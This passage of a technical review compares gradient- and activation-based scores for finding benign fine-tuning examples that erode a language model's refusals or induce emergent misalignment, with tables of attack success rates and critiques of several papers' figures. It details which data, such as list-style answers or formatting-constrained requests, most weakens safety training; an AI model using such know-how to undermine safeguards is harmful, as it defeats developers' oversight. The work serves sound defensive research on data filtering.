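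The steering experiments also suggest that some persona vectors are more closely connected to refusal than others. These experiments added a persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removed it afterward, to try to stop the model from learning the trait. With the hallucination vector, the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 61.0% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 72.3% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, even though both models still hallucinated in at least 70% of cases by the judge's measure. The sycophancy vector changed the rate by at most six percentage points. The hallucination vector may have had a larger effect because making up a fact and answering a harmful request both involve answering when the model would otherwise decline.

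Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the difference between the two vectors was large, so evidence that one persona vector predicts refusal loss does not necessarily apply to another.

### From influence functions to projection

Kowal and colleagues link the projection scores to gradient scores through influence functions, which estimate how giving one training example more weight would change a chosen output. Suppose that training has found the weights θ* that minimize the average loss. If we now add a small multiple ε of the loss on example *z*, the minimum moves slightly. The gradient of the new total must be zero at the new minimum, and differentiating this condition with respect to ε gives

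$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla\ell(z) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$$

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes its curvature. By the chain rule, the influence of *z* on any differentiable output φ is

$$I(z,\varphi) = -\nabla\varphi^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss with a single minimum, but the losses of language models aren't strictly convex. It also assumes that training has reached the minimum, while fine-tuning often stops after a few passes over the data. For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries, far too many to compute. Researchers therefore use approximations such as EK-FAC, which builds a separate estimate for each layer from much smaller matrices.

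Usually φ is the loss on a particular test answer. Kowal and colleagues argue that this favors training examples that merely share words with the answer. Their method, Concept Influence, replaces it with the projection of the model's activation onto a trait direction, *f<sub>v</sub>*(*x*′) = *v* · *a*(*x*′), where *x*′ is a test text. The gradient of this projection with respect to the weights is *J*<sub>test</sub><sup>⊤</sup>*v*. The Jacobian *J*<sub>test</sub> is the matrix of slopes that describes how each coordinate of the activation on *x*′ changes with each weight. Concept Influence is then

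$$I_v(z) = -\,(J_{\text{test}}^{\top} v)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign. Keeping it makes a positive value mean that extra weight on *z* strengthens the trait.

**Setting the curvature to the identity.** The first simplification replaces *H* with the identity matrix, which leaves

$$I_v(z) \approx -\,\nabla f_v(x')\cdot\nabla\ell(z)$$

The simplified formula ignores differences in how sharply the loss curves along each weight. Suppose two weights don't interact and have curvatures of 10 and 0.1. With a gradient of (1, 1), the full formula moves the first weight by 0.1 and the second by 10, while the simplified one moves both by 1.

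For a single step of gradient descent from the starting weights, however, this simplification makes no difference. Applying the Taylor expansion behind the gradient scores to *f<sub>v</sub>*, instead of to the loss on a harmful answer, gives the same expression multiplied by the learning rate. Before normalization, the two-anchor score also has this form, with the balance between answering and refusing as φ. At this stage, the two families differ only in the output whose change they estimate.

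The evidence on how much curvature matters is mixed. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits and found that more accurate approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on data that causes emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behavior after training on a narrow flawed task. EK-FAC was only slightly better than the plain cosine between gradients at finding the most damaging examples. This result is more relevant to language models, but the training data was deliberately bad advice, and the study measured emergent misalignment rather than refusal loss.

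**Separating out the activation.** The chain rule splits the gradient of the training loss into two parts, ∇ℓ(*z*) = *J*<sub>train</sub><sup>⊤</sup>*g*, where *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. Substituting this gives

$$I_v(z) \approx -\,v^{\top} M g, \qquad M = J_{\text{test}}\,J_{\text{train}}^{\top}$$

The split ignores weights in later layers, which affect the loss without changing this activation. Those weights don't affect *f<sub>v</sub>* either, so omitting them doesn't change the product. This step is exact if each text has a single activation vector, as Kowal and colleagues write it, but a real response has one at every token.

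**Setting the kernel to the identity.** The matrix *M*, which Kowal and colleagues call the cross-input kernel, describes how a change that training makes to the activation on one text carries over to another. They replace it with the identity matrix to avoid computing the Jacobians:

$$I_v(z) \approx -\,v\cdot g$$

Dropping *M* assumes that any change to the activation for the training text produces an identical change for the test text. But training on a recipe might change the model's activations on a request for malware much less than on other recipes, or in a different direction. Without *M*, the formula doesn't include the test text, so an example that makes the model more compliant about cooking can get the same score as one that makes it more compliant about crime.

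**Replacing the gradient with a difference in activations.** The last step replaces −*g*, the direction in which the activation should move to reduce the loss, with the difference between the activations on the training response and on the model's own response:

$$-\,v\cdot g \;\propto\; v\cdot\big[a(x,y) - a(x,\hat y)\big]$$

The right side is the projection difference. Dropping *a*(*x*, *ŷ*) gives Vector Filter.

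Kowal and colleagues justify this step with the intuition that a large loss gradient accompanies a large difference between the two responses. But *g* describes how changing the activation on a fixed text would affect the loss, while the difference compares the activations on two texts. Suppose the model gives each token of the training response a probability of 60% and always writes the most likely token. Its own response will then match the training response, so the projection difference is zero. But the loss is about 0.51 per token, and training would still change the weights.

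Kowal and colleagues call the projection scores "first-order approximations" of Concept Influence, but the term suggests more accuracy than the derivation provides. In a first-order Taylor expansion, the error becomes negligible compared with the estimate as the step shrinks. Replacing *M* with the identity, or a gradient with a difference in activations, introduces errors that don't shrink this way. Kowal and colleagues don't prove a bound on the error from any of the three replacements.

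### When the two scores disagree

Keeping *M* can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and the trait direction is *v* = (1, 0). For some training example, the activation difference is (0.6, −0.4). Projecting it onto *v* gives 0.6, so the example appears to strengthen the trait. Now suppose that

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1.0 \\ 1.0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Using the same activation difference in place of −*g*, the score with *M* included is

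$$v^{\top} M \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ -0.4 \end{pmatrix} = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 1.0 \times (-0.4) = -0.1$$

Half of the push along the trait direction carries over to the test text. All of the push along the other coordinate carries over too, but it ends up along the trait direction, where it opposes and outweighs the first effect. Training on this example would therefore slightly weaken the trait on the test text, although the example's projection is clearly positive. For this activation difference, the effect on the trait has the opposite sign from the projection whenever the second number in the top row of *M* is more than 1.5 times the first.

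These numbers are made up, so they show only that such a reversal is possible. Kowal and colleagues compared the methods' actual scores on four datasets designed to cause emergent misalignment. Projection scores generally correlated more strongly with Concept Influence than with ordinary influence functions, as we would expect if projection approximates Concept Influence. On three of the datasets, the correlation between Concept Influence and influence functions was between 0.37 and 0.45, so changing the output from a test answer to a trait direction changes the ranking substantially even when both methods use gradients and curvature. Projection also became less reliable in their removal tests when the training data was very different from the test questions, which is where replacing *M* with the identity should be least accurate.

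*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ways of scoring training data on seven language models and five tasks. Gradient-based and activation-based methods generally agreed only weakly. Agreement depended on the task but was similar across models. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that the two kinds of method can still perform similarly in practice if they often agree on which of two examples matters more, even when their full rankings differ. The activation-based methods compare the training text directly with a test text, without a trait direction, so these results are only indirect evidence about persona vectors and the compliance-shift score.

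## Experiments that train on the highest- and lowest-ranked examples

In 2024, He and colleagues ran ranking tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model. They used keywords to remove malicious prompts and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, then used several methods to select sets of 100 examples from what remained. They trained all the model's weights on each set with five random seeds.

### The tests on Llama-2

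He et al. compared the two-anchor gradient score with hidden-state similarity. Hidden-state similarity takes the final-layer activation at the last token of each response and selects the examples with the highest cosine similarity to the harmful anchors, without using a safe anchor. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench, as judged by GPT-3.5, with standard deviations in parentheses.

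| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% (8.6) | 8.2% (5.0) |
| Top 100 by two-anchor gradient score | 66.5% (5.5) | 53.3% (17.4) |
| Top 100 by hidden-state similarity | 71.0% (2.0) | 31.8% (6.0) |
| Whole dataset, one pass | 34.6% (9.2) | 44.8% (8.2) |

Before fine-tuning, the rate was 0%. The selected Alpaca examples did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which gave 65.8%. (The 54.8% given earlier for the two-anchor score comes from separate runs in which He and colleagues varied its settings.)

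The two-anchor score was less reliable at finding safe examples. Training on its bottom 100 from Alpaca gave a rate of only 3.8%, but training on its bottom 100 from Dolly gave 17.5%, about twice the rate for random examples. The Dolly result had a standard deviation of 12 points, so those examples may not be worse than random ones, but they were clearly not especially safe.

Without the safe anchor, the gradient ranking failed on both datasets. The bottom 100 examples gave higher percentages than the top 100, with 53.1% versus 46.6% on Alpaca and 47.9% versus 4.9% on Dolly.

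Hidden-state similarity failed in the same way on GSM8K, a set of math problems. Its top 100 examples gave 18.3%, while its bottom 100 gave 47.3%. The two-anchor gradient score ranked the same problems correctly, with 53.4% for the top, 41.0% for random examples and 19.4% for the bottom. He and colleagues concluded that gradients are the more dependable signal. But they used two anchors for the gradient score and only one for hidden-state similarity. Gradients with one anchor had failed just as badly, so the advantage could have come from the second anchor.

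The selected examples look harmless. All of the top Alpaca examples by hidden-state similarity were lists or bullet points, such as five ways to motivate yourself. The top examples by gradient score were more varied. Of the top 100 from Alpaca, 45 were requests for a list, and many others were requests for several steps or items. About half of the top Dolly examples by gradient score had answers that began as lists.

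The choice of harmful anchors also affected which examples the gradient score ranked highest. When He and colleagues used anchors about hate speech instead of illegal activities, 32 of the top 100 Alpaca examples were mathematics or unit conversions. Training on those 100 examples gave a rate of 40.2%, so the score may be much weaker when a developer uses a different kind of harmful anchor.

### Giving the activation score a second anchor

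Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, gave the activation score a safe anchor too. Their method, LARF, works in three steps:

1. Scale the weights of one layer at a time up and down by 10% and 20%, and count how often the model refuses 110 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill time". Choose the layer where scaling changes the number of refusals most.
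2. At that layer, average the activations at the last token of 100 harmful answers, and do the same for 100 refusals of the same requests.
3. Score each training example by its cosine similarity to the harmful average minus its similarity to the refusal average.

If *r*(*z*) is the activation for example *z*, and *r*<sub>harm</sub> and *r*<sub>safe</sub> are the two averages, the score is

$$s(z) = \frac{r(z)}{\lVert r(z)\rVert}\cdot\left(\frac{r_{\text{harm}}}{\lVert r_{\text{harm}}\rVert} - \frac{r_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert r_{\text{safe}}\rVert}\right)$$

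LARF is therefore also a projection score. The direction in parentheses runs from refusals to harmful answers, much like the compliance direction. LARF differs from the compliance-shift score mainly in that it doesn't subtract a term for the model's own response, which makes it closer to Vector Filter.

Li and colleagues compared the two-anchor gradient score with LARF, which also uses two anchors but compares activations instead of gradients. Both methods used the same 100 pairs as anchors. They trained three models on each method's top and bottom 1,000 examples from Alpaca and Dolly, and measured ASR on DirectHarm4, HarmBench and HEx-PHI, with Llama Guard 3 as judge. Across the 18 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, LARF's top examples led to a higher ASR than the gradient score's in 17 and tied in one. Its bottom examples led to a lower ASR in all 18.

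### The compliance-shift score against its rivals

Zhang and colleagues came closest to directly comparing the two families. They used the same models, datasets, benchmarks and judge as Li and colleagues and added their own compliance-shift score, but did not include an evil or sycophancy vector. The table gives ASR on DirectHarm4 after training on each score's top 1,000 examples, followed by ASR after training on its bottom 1,000. A score that predicts safety loss well has a high first number and a low second one.

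| Model and dataset | Random 1,000 | Compliance-shift | LARF | Two-anchor | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 36.75% | 63.75 / 1.50 | 50.50 / 1.25 | 51.25 / 30.00 | 30.50 / 36.50 |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 37.00% | 91.00 / 2.00 | 81.50 / 9.50 | 79.25 / 55.50 | 77.50 / 65.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 26.25% | 47.00 / 0.75 | 38.25 / 0.00 | 28.50 / 4.00 | 9.00 / 43.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 21.50% | 84.75 / 3.25 | 82.75 / 5.50 | 75.75 / 31.50 | 66.00 / 37.25 |
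| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 26.25% | 45.50 / 0.00 | 45.25 / 0.00 | 37.25 / 12.25 | 27.75 / 33.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 26.75% | 83.50 / 10.20 | 76.00 / 19.25 | 72.50 / 46.50 | 53.75 / 54.00 |

(The 10.20% in the last row is probably a misprint for 10.25%, since every other figure for this benchmark is a multiple of 0.25.)

The compliance-shift score beat the two-anchor score at both ends of the ranking in all 18 combinations. The difference was largest for the lowest-ranked examples, which matter most to a developer looking for safe data. On Dolly, training on the two-anchor score's lowest-ranked examples gave rates of 31.5% to 55.5%, compared with about 10% or less for the compliance-shift score.

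LARF's results were much closer to those of the compliance-shift score. On Qwen2.5 with Alpaca, training on LARF's top examples did slightly more damage than training on the compliance-shift score's top examples, as measured by HarmBench (24.5% against 23.5%) and HEx-PHI (25.5% against 23.5%). The two methods' bottom examples gave identical results on all three benchmarks. LARF was also faster, ranking 10,000 Alpaca examples in about 10 minutes, compared with half an hour for the compliance-shift score.

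GradSafe ranked the Alpaca examples in the wrong order on all three models. The reversal was largest for Llama-3.1, where training on the highest-ranked examples gave 9% and training on the lowest-ranked gave 43%. Li and colleagues found nearly the same reversal, with 7.5% and 41%. Their version of the score ignores the training response, which may be why it does so badly.

### Problems with the comparison

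Several figures in Zhang and colleagues' tables can't be right. The clearest problem is with SEAL, which trains a model to rank the data instead of computing a score from gradients or activations. *SEAL* (2024) calls this bilevel data selection, meaning that one optimization problem is nested inside another. The inner problem fits the language model to weighted training examples, and the outer one adjusts the example weights so that the fitted model also does well on a separate set of safe data.

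Zhang and colleagues report the same ASR, to two decimal places, for SEAL's top 1,000 examples as for its bottom 1,000 in 16 of 18 combinations. Training on two different sets of data would almost never produce so many identical results. In all 18 combinations, the figures for the bottom examples also match those Li and colleagues had published for SEAL. Li and colleagues give the same numbers for both ends of the ranking. Zhang and colleagues apparently copied these results instead of running SEAL themselves. Neither paper's figures can show how well SEAL ranks examples.

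One of the two exceptions is in the table of top examples, which gives 6.55% for the two-anchor gradient score and 15.17% for SEAL for Qwen2.5 and Alpaca on HEx-PHI. SEAL's figure is 6.55% everywhere else, so Zhang and colleagues probably swapped the two numbers, which would make the gradient score look worse than it was.

The results for random data are also doubtful. For each model, Zhang and colleagues report exactly the same HEx-PHI rate after training on random Alpaca examples as after training on random Dolly examples. On DirectHarm4, their rates for random Dolly data are 18 to 33 points below those of Li and colleagues. This difference matters for judging the gradient score, because its lowest-ranked Dolly examples were more damaging than random data in Zhang and colleagues' tests but less damaging in Li and colleagues' tests. The two papers also report different HarmBench rates for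 the models before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues give 9.5% for Llama-3 and 3.5% for Llama-3.1, and Zhang and colleagues give the same two figures reversed.

In both papers, the authors' own method performed best, but they had more reason to tune it than the methods they compared it with. Training Llama-3.1 on LARF's top-ranked Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 49.5% on DirectHarm4 in Li and colleagues' experiment, but only 38.25% in Zhang and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues report 47% for their own compliance-shift score, which is lower than Li and colleagues' result for LARF. Their claim to have improved on LARF is therefore weak, especially since they don't report how much their results vary between training runs. The correlation above 0.9 that they report doesn't support the claim, because it is with GPT-4's compliance ratings, not with ASR after training.

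There is stronger evidence that activation scores outperform the two-anchor score. Both papers found this advantage, and at the bottom of the ranking it was often larger than the disagreements between the papers. However, both groups were promoting an activation score.

### Deleting the top fifth

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their ranking helps with more ordinary datasets. They took 10,000 random examples from Alpaca or Dolly and, for each method, removed the 2,000 it ranked highest and trained on the rest. The table gives ASR on DirectHarm4.

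| Model and dataset | Before training | Nothing deleted | Compliance-shift | LARF | Two-anchor | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% | 15.00% | 17.75% | 17.75% |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 60.00% | 62.50% | 78.50% | 74.25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% | 39.50% | 52.00% | 58.25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 47.00% | 50.25% | 71.50% | 78.75% |
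| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% | 34.75% | 60.25% | 59.75% |

The table leaves out Qwen2.5 with Dolly because Zhang and colleagues' results for it appear to contain another copying error. On all three benchmarks, the Qwen2.5 rates with nothing deleted are identical to the Llama-3 rates after filtering Dolly with the two-anchor score. The GradSafe results for the two models are also identical.

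In the remaining five cases, filtering with the compliance-shift score undid 29% to 86% of the rise in ASR, and filtering with the two-anchor score undid 1% to 55%. Zhang and colleagues don't report a model trained on 8,000 randomly chosen examples, so some of the improvement may come from training on less data. That wouldn't explain why the activation scores did better, because it would affect every method.

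Li and colleagues did compare against random deletion, using training data for code, medicine and mathematics. Deleting the 2,000 examples that LARF ranked highest, out of 10,000, lowered ASR on DirectHarm4, with GPT-4o as judge, by at most six percentage points more than random deletion did. In one of the nine cases it made no difference. This effect is very modest, given that training on LARF's top- and bottom-ranked Alpaca examples had produced ASRs of 49.5% and 0.25% on the same benchmark.

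### A score based on parameter drift

Most ranking tests compare only the highest- and lowest-ranked examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* also tests the middle of the ranking, using a new gradient score called SQSD, which measures whether training on an example would move the weights in a dangerous direction.

SQSD replaces the gradients of anchor examples with the weight changes from complete training runs. The researchers fine-tune a model on 3,000 unsafe examples and take the change in its weights as the danger direction. They get a safety direction by training the model to prefer safe answers in a dataset of 10,000 comparisons. For each candidate *z*, they compute Δ*W<sub>m</sub>*(*z*), the change that one gradient step would make to weight matrix *m*, and add up

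$$\text{SQSD}(z) = \sum_m \left[\left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z)\rVert},\, \hat V_{\text{danger},m}\right\rangle - \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z)\rVert},\, \hat V_{\text{safety},m}\right\rangle\right]$$

The hats mean each direction has length 1. As in the two-anchor score, an example scores high if its step points toward the harmful reference and away from the safe one. But here the reference directions show where harmful and safe training end up, not just where they begin.

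To test the score, the researchers took five groups of 1,000 examples, spaced evenly from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and trained a separate model on each. If the score works across the whole dataset, ASR should fall from each group to the next. They compared SQSD with LARF, both of He and colleagues' methods, a score based mainly on gradient size, and a reward model that rates the harmfulness of the text. They did not include the compliance-shift score. The table shows some of the results for Dolly on CategoricalHarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions, with Llama Guard 3 as judge. The SQSD results use a danger direction from BeaverTails, a dataset with unsafe answers.

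| Model | Score | Group 1 (highest) | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 (lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | SQSD | 71.27% | 29.45% | 10.18% | 7.27% | 2.55% |
| Qwen3-8B | LARF | 84.18% | 70.91% | 12.73% | 18.91% | 1.09% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 59.82% | 14.91% | 4.55% | 13.82% | 5.45% |
| Qwen3-8B | Two-anchor | 3.45% | 28.91% | 38.73% | 22.36% | 15.64% |
| Llama-2-7B | SQSD | 45.27% | 14.73% | 5.45% | 2.55% | 0.36% |
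| Llama-2-7B | LARF | 1.27% | 3.45% | 15.82% | 6.55% | 1.64% |
| Llama-2-7B | Reward model | 44.36% | 6.00% | 6.00% | 1.64% | 0.00% |
| Llama-2-7B | Two-anchor | 22.36% | 4.36% | 4.73% | 2.00% | 11.82% |

SQSD was tested on three models, two datasets and two choices of danger direction, and ASR fell at every step in 10 of the 12 tests. The same happened in one of six tests for the two-anchor score, one of six for the reward model, and none for the other methods. On average, SQSD's top group had an ASR 49.9 points higher than its bottom group. The difference was 43.8 points for the reward model, about 34 for LARF and about 7 for the two-anchor score.

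The reward model's success is surprising because it scores only the text, without using the model that will be trained. Llama Guard also did well in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where its top 1,000 examples did more damage than the two-anchor score's in 10 of 18 combinations.

LARF had the largest difference of any method on Qwen3-8B with Dolly, at 83 points, but almost none on Llama-2. The Llama-2 result may be due to the layer search, which started at layer 11 and chose layer 11, so a better layer could lie below it.

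The researchers' implementation may have weakened the two-anchor score. He et al. subtract similarity to one safe average, which cancels whatever the anchors share, but this version subtracts similarity to two safe averages, each at full weight. A feature common to all three averages then counts once in an example's favor and twice against it, so an example can score low just because it resembles all three.

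SQSD has a more serious problem of its own, because a developer would need to fine-tune the model on harmless data before scoring a dataset with it. The researchers found that SQSD works best at weights where a small movement along the danger direction changes safety a lot, so they compute the danger term at a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from late in a trial run on Alpaca or Dolly. When they used a less sensitive starting point on Qwen3-8B with Dolly, the difference between the top and bottom groups fell from 69 points to 37.

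The researchers usually chose the most sensitive checkpoint, but sometimes took a lower-ranked one when the first choice did not predict the harm consistently. They report doing this in three of the 12 tests. Because they chose settings partly by looking at the results they wanted to predict, the 10 successes out of 12 overstate how well SQSD would do on a new dataset. A fair test would set the rule for choosing a checkpoint before seeing the results.

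### The examples in between

Testing only the highest- and lowest-ranked groups can mislead, as LARF's results on Qwen3-8B show. The gap between these groups was wider for LARF (84% and 1%) than for SQSD (71% and 3%), but LARF's second group still gave 71%, compared with 29% for SQSD's. A developer who deleted only LARF's top group would leave another very damaging group in the data.

Even after testing all five groups separately, we can't tell what they would do together. If each example added a fixed amount to ASR, the average over the five groups would be about the same whichever method ranked them, because every ranking covers the same dataset. But on Qwen3-8B with Dolly, the average was 20% for the reward model's groups, 24% for SQSD's and 38% for LARF's. Some of this variation may be chance, since each figure comes from one trained model, but it suggests that the damage an example does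 depends on the other examples it is trained with. For example, a thousand numbered lists may teach a model to start every answer with "1.", while the same lists mixed with essays and translations may not.

The amount of data matters too. In He and colleagues' tests, training on 100 random Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 13.0%, while training on the whole dataset gave 34.6%, even though the model saw each example only once instead of five times. Low-ranked data is also not always safe. When Guo and colleagues trained on the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, ASR still exceeded 52%. Large real datasets, such as the Tulu 3 data that Reddy and colleagues filtered, are more varied, so tests on a few hundred or thousand extreme examples are a poor guide to how much filtering would help there.

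Some low-ranked examples may be safe only because they teach the model very little. For Llama-3, LARF's bottom 1,000 Dolly responses averaged 14 tokens, compared with 320 for its top 1,000, so the bottom set contained far less text to learn from. In the SQSD experiments that ranked Dolly by response length alone, training on the group with the shortest answers, which averaged three tokens, gave an ASR of only 1.82%. He et al. tested what their model had learned from GSM8K and found that accuracy on new problems rose from 18.4% to 21.0% after training on the most damaging examples, but only to 19.2% after training on the least damaging ones. That difference is within the variation between runs, so it remains unclear whether the safer examples were also less useful.

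## Experiments that remove flagged data and retrain

A developer who filters a dataset usually wants to keep most of it, so removal tests are closer to real use than tests on the two ends of a ranking. In Zhang and colleagues' removal test on Alpaca and Dolly, filtering by projection scores prevented more refusal loss than filtering by gradient scores. Three other studies give conflicting results. Kowal and colleagues found gradients more reliable when the training data is very different from the test questions. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, found that an activation score performed better than a gradient score. (Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.) Reddy and colleagues got good results from gradients but didn't test a projection score.

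### Evil and sycophancy in half-flawed datasets

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each with equal numbers of sound and flawed examples. The flawed examples were biased opinions with invented statistics, dangerous medical advice, code with security holes, or wrong solutions to GSM8K math problems. A judge model scored the fine-tuned models' answers for evil or sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 100. The experiments measured changes in these traits, not whether the models refused fewer harmful requests.

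The researchers ranked the examples with Vector Filter, the projection difference, ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence, which combines gradients with a trait direction. They then deleted the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model. For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The projection scores beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the training prompts resemble the test questions. On the flawed mathematics, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions.

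Projection might miss harmful examples in the mathematics data. In one problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the flawed solution gives a total of 144 instead of 72. The answer is not hostile, so its activations may not lie far along the evil direction, even if training on many such answers makes the model more evil. A gradient score could still detect the example because it estimates how training on the answer would change the weights.

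Kowal and colleagues recommend gradients when the training and test domains differ a lot, and projection when they are similar. Their results only partly support this advice, because the evidence for gradients when the domains differ comes mainly from one trait in one model. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets, including mathematics, and was the best of the four methods on opinions and medical advice. In Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use a trait direction, for both evil and sycophancy.

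The gradient methods also used information that a developer wouldn't have before training. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the flawed data, collected its answers to the test questions, and computed the gradient scores from the answers that the judge rated highest for the trait. The projection scores need only the original model. Some of the gradient methods' advantage on mathematics may come from using examples of the fine-tuned model's misbehavior.

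The methods often selected different examples for deletion, and even the rankings from the two gradient methods were at best moderately correlated. Yet deleting either method's top examples reduced the trait, so there are probably more damaging examples than any one method ranks at the top.

Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make a model much more evil than training on everything. Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the full insecure-code dataset and about 10 after training on the selected examples. The sound examples in the full dataset seem to have suppressed the trait, which is another sign that an example's effect depends on the rest of the data.

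Kowal and colleagues also tested a real dataset, the English part of Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by people. About 2–3% of the collection is toxic. When they trained Qwen2-7B-Base, a model without instruction training, on all of it, the model's score for following instructions over several turns of conversation rose from 38 to 67, and its evil score rose from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter rated safest, the model reached the same instruction score with an evil score of 0.8.

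Raw projection worked best of the four methods, but the total rise in the evil score was less than two points on a 100-point scale. Training on less data also tended to lower the score, and Kowal and colleagues don't describe a comparison with removing a random 5% of the data. The test can't measure refusal loss, because the model began without the safety training that benign fine-tuning might weaken.

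### When a judge can simply read the data

Dangerous medical advice is easy to recognize, so a developer may not need gradients or activations to find it. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), compared gradient and activation methods with a language model that reads each example. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they deleted the half of the mixture it ranked highest and retrained. GPT-4o judged whether the retrained models' answers showed emergent misalignment.

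| Method | Share of risky advice deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random deletion | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation change | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Activation probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

The probe is closely related to Vector Filter. Rosser and Lee train a simple classifier to separate the activations of responses that show a behavior from those of responses that show its opposite. They then project each training example onto the classifier's direction. The activation-change method instead compares the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, so it requires training the model first.

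Influence functions found slightly more of the risky advice than the activation-change method did, but removing the data they flagged and retraining left twice as much misalignment. The activation-change method may have caught more of the damaging examples despite finding fewer flawed ones overall. Influence functions may not have beaten random deletion. The difference was 1.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance given that Rosser and Lee collected 800 answers per model.

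Judging examples by their content helps less when every example is flawed. Paulo and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B only on bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. Deleting the 20% of examples that influence functions ranked highest lowered this to about 40%, while deleting a random 20% barely changed it. Deleting the 20% that WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated most harmful made no significant difference either, because WildGuard had little basis for ranking examples that were all bad.

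Paulo and colleagues replaced half of the bad advice with good advice. WildGuard distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for influence functions, but filtering with influence functions reduced misalignment at least as much. A higher AUC for finding flawed examples therefore doesn't guarantee better filtering, because some flawed examples do much more damage than others.

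Paulo and colleagues found that deleting the top-ranked fifth of the data lowered misalignment by only five percentage points, even though the ranking was good. They averaged over 12 training runs, so the small effect is unlikely to be an accident of one run. Deleting a fifth still leaves 80% of the data, and they found that a random 5% of the bad advice was enough to make the model about as misaligned as the whole dataset did.

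Deletion can also fail because no small part of the data is responsible for the behavior. Rosser and Lee trained OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples from its developers' fine-tuning data and studied seven behaviors, including bold formatting, a liberal political lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they deleted the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked highest. On most behaviors, no method did better than random deletion. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", but deleting 10% of the data didn't make the model tell users their feelings were valid any less often.

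Refusal was the main exception. The probe and the language-model judge both found the examples that taught the model to refuse, and deleting them reduced refusals. Training on coding problems alone brought out the other behaviors somewhat but did not increase refusal. When Rosser and Lee added the examples most associated with refusal to the coding data, the model began refusing again. This test concerns data that teaches refusal, whereas benign fine-tuning weakens refusals a model already has, but it shows that a filter can make a model less safe by deleting the wrong examples.

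### Preference data that rewarded harmful answers

Goodfire studied refusal loss in a different kind of training, direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses two responses to each prompt and makes the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one. OLMo 2 7B went through DPO after supervised fine-tuning, and its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published checkpoints from before and after DPO.

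Preference training had made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests that included formatting instructions. It still refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but if the user added "no more than 50 words", it complied 95% of the time. Before preference training, it had refused both versions. Xiao and Aranguri measured this effect on 120 harmful requests with similar formatting instructions, taken from real conversations. They sampled 100 answers to each request and used GPT-5-mini to judge whether the answers were harmful.

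Their score uses 150 other prompts on which only the later checkpoint gives harmful answers. If *y*<sub>before</sub> and *y*<sub>after</sub> are the two checkpoints' responses to prompt *x*, the direction is

$$v = \text{mean}\,\big[a(x, y_{\text{after}}) - a(x, y_{\text{before}})\big]$$

The checkpoint from before preference training reads both responses and supplies all the activations. A preference pair *z* with an accepted and a rejected response then gets the score

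$$s(z) = \cos\big(v,\; a(x, y_{\text{accepted}}) - a(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

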